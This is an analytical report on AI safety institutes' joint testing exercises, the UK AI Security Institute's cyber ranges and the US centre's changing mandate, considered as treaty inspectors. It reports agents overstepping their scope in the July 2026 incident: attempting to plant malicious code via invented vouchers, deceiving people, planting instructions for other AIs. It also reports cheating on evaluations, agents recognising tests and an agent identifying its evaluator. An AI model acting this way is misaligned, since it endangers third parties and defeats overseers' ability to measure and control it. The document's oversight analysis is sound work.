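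Seah and colleagues don't name the models. Model A, which is larger and has closed weights, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks depending on the language, averaging 46%. Model B, which is smaller and has open weights, averaged 23%. These figures mix safety with competence. If an agent failed a risky but benign task for technical reasons, the testers counted that as a failure, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the benign tasks. In Farsi, incompetence made the agents look safer than they were, because they often began a harmful task and could not finish it. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it, which an inspector who recorded only the pass rate would miss.

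In a few cases the agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. When a tester asked for a fake identity and an application for a US Social Security number, one agent complied and called the task an exercise. Some of these cases came from unrealistic tools, but they still matter for inspection because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

Grading had also become harder. Of the two models used as judges, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They tended to be too lenient, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter than the human graders. The human figures also differ slightly within the report. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French section.

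The British institute led the other half, on cybersecurity. It ran the tests together with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms. They gave two openly released models, E and F, the 40 Cybench exercises and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. They first agreed on a baseline with ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time to see what difference it made:

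- The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench.
- Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (In their list of key findings, Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F, which contradicts their own analysis.)
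- Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes.
- Removing one of the agent's tools lowered scores only slightly, because the agents found ways round the loss. They ran Python through the command line, for example.

Some of the tasks were faulty. A keyword search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. So the scores may understate what the models could do.

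The results also varied between attempts. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and Model E did the same on 39. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove, but the tests on fraud and leaks used only one run for each model and language.

### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. The table summarizes its findings. The pilot report names only the three members that led the pilot, though others gave some input.

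| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Input on analysis | Did not take part |
| Japan | No record | Co-led, ran models | Translated and graded |
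| Australia | No record | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | No record | Supplied a benchmark, graded | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | No record | Translated and graded | Ran models |
| European Union | No record | Input on analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | No record | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
| Kenya | No record | Graded | Wrote tasks, translated and graded |

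Eight of the ten members have therefore run a model in at least one exercise, more than their 2024 budgets might have suggested. But only Singapore and the United Kingdom did so every time, and they also wrote most of the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues distinguish between contributing content to a test and controlling how it runs. Kenya contributed tasks to the 2025 exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian institute to check the first two.

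Adan and colleagues warn that the reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. For an inspectorate, the reason matters less than the result, because in a dispute most members could comment on a British or Singaporean test but might struggle to repeat it alone.

There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues found none in print by October 2026. UK AISI reports that the members met in Seoul that year to discuss the science of evaluation. The network has also published guidance on the subject.

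### Inspect

The joint exercises became easier to run partly because of Inspect, an open-source program that the British institute wrote for evaluating models. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that specifies how the model should attempt them (for instance, with which prompts and tools), and a "scorer" that grades the result. The program logs each message and tool use. Another institute can rerun the test or read the log to see where a model went wrong.

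In the pilot, the institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's own testing platform, and spent time afterwards working out why their results differed. For the cybersecurity tests of February 2025, they agreed on prompts beforehand and ran everything in Inspect. The network reported that this sped up the review. In the third exercise, the British institute suggested code to convert the different formats that model providers use into Inspect's standard form. Singapore kept using Moonshot for the tests of language, fraud and leaks, so the network still has two systems.

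Sharing Inspect also helps a treaty because its code is open, so a suspicious government could read it and would not have to trust its British developers. But shared software also spreads mistakes. If ten institutes run the task with the misnamed file, they will all get the same wrong score and may take their agreement as proof that it is right. A treaty body would want at least one tester to build its own version of the important tasks.

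### When two institutes disagree

Suppose a treaty forbids the release of any model that solves more than 45% of a set of 200 dangerous tasks. One institute runs the set on a new model, which solves 80 tasks, or 40%. Another runs the same set on the same model and counts 100, or 50%. The two institutes would disagree about whether the treaty allows the release.

Chance could account for some of the difference. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its random error, and for a share p of n tasks it is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n):

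- First institute: √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) = 3.46 percentage points
- Second institute: √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.54 percentage points
- Difference between them: √(3.46² + 3.54²) = 4.95 percentage points

The ten-point gap is about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. It should be even rarer than that, because the formula treats each institute's tasks as a separate random sample, but both institutes ran the same tasks, and some of those will be easy for the model in both tests and others hard in both. So the institutes probably used different settings.

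It's impossible to tell from that which of them is right. Each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so the first institute's result is compatible with anything from 33% to 47% and the second's with 43% to 57%. Both ranges include the limit. Pooling the results would give the treaty body 180 successes in 400 attempts, or exactly 45%.

A bigger test would reduce random error, and with about 2,400 tasks each institute could narrow its margin of error to two points. But tasks that measure dangerous abilities are expensive to write, and adding more would not remove a difference in the institutes' settings. In the pilot's SQuAD 2.0 test, the British and American scores were nine points apart even though both margins of error were under half a point.

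The treaty would therefore have to specify the settings, including the prompts, tools, temperature, number of attempts, length limits and method of grading. This makes the results comparable, but it can make them all too low. A developer that knows the official settings could train its model to do badly under them, and a criminal who gets hold of the model will not use those settings.

The treaty body could instead use the highest score that any institute achieves, since a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. But the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If ten institutes each tested a model whose true score was 40%, and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 45%, and the treaty body would ban the model roughly half the time.

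Under the better procedure suggested by the pilot, institutes whose scores differ exchange code and logs, find the cause and run the test again. They accept an unusually high score only if others can reproduce it. This worked for school mathematics among three friendly governments. It would be much harder for tests on biological weapons, where the logs could be dangerous, and harder still if one of the institutes were Chinese.

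### Public models and unreleased ones

The institutes chose the models for the three exercises themselves. The pilot, the language tests and the cybersecurity tests used models that anyone could download, so the institutes did not need developers' permission. Only the tests on fraud and leaks included a closed model. The exercises therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether different institutes' results are comparable, but almost none about whether the institutes could get access to closed models.

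With open weights, the institutes could have looked inside the models, as Scholefield and colleagues want treaty inspectors to do, but they examined only what the models wrote and did. They also withheld some information that an inspector would have to publish. Vij and colleagues name their two models but don't say which score belongs to which, and the report on agents names none of its models. Withholding this was reasonable in an exercise about methods, and perhaps it made cooperation easier, but as a result no developer has yet had to answer for a result from the network.

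The British and American institutes came closer to an inspection in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They looked at the models' abilities in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and software development. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted the joint test of the Anthropic model among the first real signs of collaboration between the institutes. Hersey doubted that the collaboration would last, because Britain seemed to be moving away from making companies submit their models and the future of the American institute was unclear.

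Unlike the network's exercises, these two tests were run on commercially sensitive models that had not yet been released. But they still depended on the companies' consent and involved only two of the network's ten members.

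## The British institute after its change of name

The British institute ran models in all three joint exercises and tested two unreleased ones with the Americans, so it has more experience relevant to inspection than almost any other member. Its record since the change of name includes a very hard hacking test and a serious accident involving models in its care.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's renewed focus would protect citizens from people who use AI against them. He also called it a step towards "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". The two aims are compatible if people adopt AI faster once they trust it, as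 the government expected.

The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, in a letter that his department was addressing those matters through other programmes, such as a competition to find ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, starting with subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. In his letter, Kyle also kept loss of control in the remit, because he thought risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He had told the institute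 to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, "open or closed".

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but critics took the change more seriously. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who feared that the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". One was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Kyle's remarks closely resembled the American government's line that countries should not be risk-averse about AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that it had focused on security from the start.

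Hogarth was only partly right. The UK government had put both safety and security in scope when it founded the institute, and in early 2024 the institute had a team for the effects of AI on individuals and society. But that work continued after the change of name. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, includes later studies of how chatbots persuade people, flatter them and inform voters, as well as grants to 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. No title on the list mentions bias, before the change or after it, so the institute seems to have given up a subject it had published little about. That loss would hardly matter to a treaty on dangerous models, but the institute's closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies might, because a rival government would have to trust the results.

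### Staff and money

In June 2023 the department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 UK AISI had over 30 technical researchers, and the AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff, according to its home page. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) claims that the testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body. The institute's technical staff is still small compared with the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues think the leading AI companies employ.

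The institute mentions "substantial funding" on its home page but gives no amount. The one large sum it has published is the £27 million that its alignment grants had reached by February 2026, part of which came from outside partners.

### How a test before release comes about

The institute first chooses a model. According to UK AISI, it has picked systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability. It then needs the developer's consent. Under voluntary agreements with the major developers, it gets access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The developer can also let the institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and gave testers what Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve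 frontier AI model security* calls "deep system access" to look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

The institute runs the tests on its own computers and tells the developer what it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute also shares findings with national security bodies and foreign governments. The developer then decides whether and when to release the model.

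For a long time the public saw little of this testing. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, but Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed published evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The institute had reported on 22 other models without naming them. Testers had tried 1.8 million times to get past those models' safeguards, and every model's safeguards failed at least some of the time.

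In 2026 the institute became more open and published results for named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Judging by their titles, these reports concern hacking or misbehaviour, and none gives a named company's results on biological weapons. The institute has good reason to be cautious, but under a treaty the other parties would have to take Britain's word on one of the dangers they care about most.

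### Zero Energy

The institute's most ambitious published test so far is Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design.

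The designers had planted a route to the goal in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so nobody knew in advance whether a model could get through. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) reports that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for general business, administration and research. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the machines monitors for attacks. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of the research section's administrator password, which an attacker can use much like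 the password itself. The testers gave it this goal and no hints.

The institute tested three OpenAI models. The table combines figures from Help Net Security with run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
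| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the result a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

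Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence, though they don't show that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher than that. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Diario TI, tested it from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, more than four days, so some of them ran at the same time. Once a range exists, an inspector with enough computing power could therefore get a clear answer within a week of receiving a model.

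The institute states several limits on what the result means:

- The developer's safeguards were off, so the test does not show what the public version would do.
- The network had automatic defences but no security team, and so the test could not measure whether a model can evade one.
- One protective feature of Windows was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
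- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.
- The models started in a better position than the designers intended. An error in the network's settings let them reach internal systems directly, without first breaking into the machines on its edge.

The institute also thinks the result is a minimum, because the models could do better with more money, better tools or a human guide. The NCSC's Peter Haigh accepted the caveats but still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help.

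The error in the settings is the test's most troublesome limitation. The test gives convincing evidence of what the models can do once they reach the internal systems, but much weaker evidence of how they would get there. If a treaty body wanted to halt a model based on this test, the developer's government would probably raise the error as its first objection. The institute plans a new version with one starting point inside the network and another outside.

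A test that a model passes every time also reveals little about the next model. The institute can still compare times and costs, but it needs a harder range to measure how much further abilities have grown, and the current one took five months to build. A treaty inspector would have to build new tests constantly to keep up.

### The accident of July 2026

The institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off, a precaution it had not taken that July. In the July exercise, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on an old range and a new one. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of these runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

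Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went wrong, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave because the cases were connected. One agent left accounts and instructions behind, and agents in other runs found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. Agents also tried to deceive other people directly and to plant instructions for other AI systems. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

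The agents had not escaped from their test environment, because the institute had given them the internet deliberately. Several other things went wrong:

- Faulty instructions led the agents in some runs to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went too far in some runs where the instructions were right.
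- Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. With earlier models the institute had not been sure that it needed to.
- The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed until 28 July, when the security team saw unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

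The institute had seen signs of trouble before. In April it had published a test in which an agent in a sealed environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Other testers had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had told it on 29 July that a faulty set-up had let models reach the public internet.

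The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work, though not all. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control of internet access, started to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. Even so, the error in Zero Energy's settings got past the institute's review a few weeks later, though it stayed inside the simulation.

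An inspector must be able to hold dangerous models safely. It will often handle them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, because safeguards may hide what a model can do. Precautions such as cutting off an agent's internet access also keep a test from revealing everything a real attacker might do with it, so the inspector would have to decide how much realism to give up.

A pause would also have much more serious consequences under a treaty. In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers could continue only if the institutes were satisfied. If the only capable institute stopped its riskiest tests for two months, governments would have to either halt every developer that institute covers or let them continue unchecked. A treaty would need at least two institutes able to run the most dangerous tests, and an outside body to inspect the institutes.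 The British institute moved toward outside inspection when it said it intended to have the research group METR review the July incident.

### How much of an inspector it is

The institute does best on comparability. Other national institutes use its Inspect software, it has published more of its testing tools, and in July 2026 it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. The Zero Energy range would be harder to share. Another institute would need it to repeat the result, but if it became public, developers could train models on its solution.

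The institute's access to models is good but insecure. No law lets it demand access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and the White House asked developers to temporarily hold back other models. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country that depends on others' technology cannot count on any arrangement being permanent.

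The institute can test American developers' models while those developers cooperate, and Chinese models when their weights are published. It found that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models during 2027. The institute could test such a model on the day of its release, but nobody could recall the weights once they were published.

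Whether the institute counts as independent depends on who is judging. It is more independent of the developers than their own testers are, but on the day it was renamed the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore uses of AI in public services. The institute is a directorate of a ministry, and Kyle's letter shows that a minister can instruct it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. An ally might agree, but China probably would not, because the institute has links with British defence and depends on American companies.

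The institute has almost no means of detection. It tests the models it receives or can download and does not look for undeclared ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan suggested in October that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop AI verification in the future.

The institute's power to act on its findings is nearly as weak. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, within days of the tests in which it broke into Zero Energy every time. The institute published its findings on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, and the prime minister saw the findings before he spoke on 30 November about keeping AI under human control.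 The findings may have influenced the safeguards and the speech, but the institute could not have delayed the release. The government also plans to amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents. This would help after an accident like July's but would not by itself allow the institute to stop a model.

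## The American institute under three names

Most of the leading developers whose models the British institute tests are American, so the American institute would probably be the most important tester under a treaty. But in 2026 it had a budget of about $10 million and lost two directors, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

### From safety to standards

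Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, published a strategy for the institute on 21 May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, she based it on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices and support coordination around them. On the same day, Raimondo announced that she would bring the world's AI safety institutes together near San Francisco.

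President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", but also said that the centre would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint is also an odd criticism of the old institute, which had no power to limit anybody, so Lutnick was probably attacking Biden's AI policy in general.

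Much of the work carried over. The centre stayed in NIST and would still write voluntary guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The domestic testing task force, whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

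The international part of the mandate changed most. Lutnick's list of tasks does not mention the network or any allied institute. He directs the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. A treaty on AI would regulate American technologies, and foreign governments would help to write and enforce it. The United States would presumably not call the rules of a treaty it had signed unnecessary, but the other parties would still have good reason to doubt the centre when it cleared an American model, because its written duties include defending American firms against foreign rules.

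Lutnick also asked the centre to look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in the systems of "adversaries". He gave it the lead only in unclassified evaluations, a limit that became important a year later.

By March 2026 the centre had five focus areas (NIST, 2026): the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment comes closest to Raimondo's goals.

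### The consortium and the third name

The institute's industry group also dropped "safety" from its name. NIST had set up the AI Safety Consortium in 2024 to collect advice from companies, universities and others on how to measure AI safety. In May 2026 it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The group had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had published no record of its meetings or achievements. The new consortium had six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The British institute had given up bias as a subject.

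In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports. As a result, the centre had its third name, CAISSI, by mid-October. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

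The order gives the new term the old legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. The treaty proposals use "superintelligence" for what they are meant to prevent, so American negotiators and their counterparts could easily misunderstand each other unless the treaty defined the word.

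### Money and directors

In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director in 2024, called it a "nimble entity" that could respond to a fast-changing technology. It has stayed small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year, the same as CSIS found in 2024. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the British institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, or a little under $60 million. Both funding ratios fit CSIS's estimate of £50 million a year for Britain much better than the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues reported.

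The $10 million has to cover salaries as well as computers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty used a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips. At that price, the whole sum would buy 320 chips. The centre can call on other departments, and Transformer says people widely credit it with some of the best technical staff in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. But it is hard to see how anyone could do a treaty inspector's testing on this budget.

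The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was behind his removal, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

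The officials who spoke to the newspaper about Burns's removal did not describe a concern about conflicts of interest, though a government might reasonably hesitate to let a recent employee of one company judge that company and its rivals. A White House that can remove the director within a week can also make his successors careful about what they find.

### When the public reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2026, the week after Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the executive order into effect. The centre was to keep testing models internally. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House spokeswoman it quotes praised Cairncross without addressing the instruction. Transformer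 also dates the halt to June. The Associated Press reported in November that Congress began asking about it in August.

NIST's own publications account for most of the difference, because the centre published two more assessments after the June order:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model with open weights. The 21-page report has the date 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July.
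- NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later in July. It covers another Chinese model and is joint work with the British institute.

The order came in June and the last two reports in July. NIST's list of AI news had no newer assessment in mid-November, so the centre appears to have published none from August until at least then.

It is unclear why these two got through. Officials may have allowed them because both concerned Chinese models whose weights were public or about to be, so neither could expose an American company's secrets. The centre's April assessment was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's news pages list no assessment of an American model for 2026, so China could easily dismiss the centre as a tool of competition.

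The officials had presented the halt as temporary. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework required by the executive order, but more than three months later the reports had not resumed.

The centre then lost another public record. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. It took the page down within a week without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished the executive order. The agreements may well have survived, and Microsoft describes its own in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. But outsiders must now ask the companies what access the American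 government has.

### A framework that nobody could read

The executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit their most advanced models to the government voluntarily. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu describes the procedure:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark that measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
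2. The director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order calls these "covered frontier models".
3. Developers that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Thirty days should be enough if the test already exists. The British institute needed about four days to run GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy. The second step is the weak point. Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and skilled staff, and they don't depend on developers for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision.

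This procedure also reduces the centre's role. Lutnick had given it the lead in unclassified evaluations only, which excludes any tests that the government classifies. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House national security memo from the same week mentions security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats.

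Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework, its metrics or a starting date. On the day the White House announced that the framework was final, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how it decides to restrict access to a model. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers who fear sudden interruptions under a "black-box" process might turn to Chinese models, and they wanted Congress to put the rules into law. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that the framework was still secret on 6 October.

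A government has good reasons to keep the questions in such a test secret, but it can still publish its method and threshold. Treaty partners would need at least those to verify compliance.

### Work that continued

The centre was still publishing technical work in October, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

That month NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the centre had developed with the NSA and CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, it deals with AI agents that, without instruction, undermine their operators' rules and safeguards. It contains ten voluntary practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It advises developers to watch for unexpected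 activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

The guidance is relevant to testers too, because it covers evaluation as well as training. It recommends the monitoring that the British institute lacked in July. The guidance also widens the centre's scope in practice. Lutnick had told the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks and named hacking, biological dangers and chemical weapons, but the incidents of 2026 showed that agents disobeying their operators are a demonstrable risk too.

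Also in October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test it had built with the centre. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it.

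DualChem would be useful to an inspector, particularly since existing tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but the company published the results. The company builds tests for private customers as well as governments. An inspector could use a contractor's test but would have to be able to run and check it independently.

### Closer to the White House

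CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a report by The Information on 12 October 2026, describes a plan to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a share in running the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

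The Associated Press account of 8 November is more cautious. Two former officials told the agency that people at the centre "recently were asked to informally report to an office of the White House". The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Both accounts describe a shift towards the White House, but neither establishes whether the three officials had moved. The centre is still formally part of NIST.

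There is a serious argument for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to the people who decide on AI. Events earlier in the year support this. The administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but according to Transformer the centre had only a peripheral part in these decisions. Fall was briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence on the outcome.

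Closeness to power also seems to have helped the British institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the publication Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than its American counterpart. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press expected the American centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from the move.

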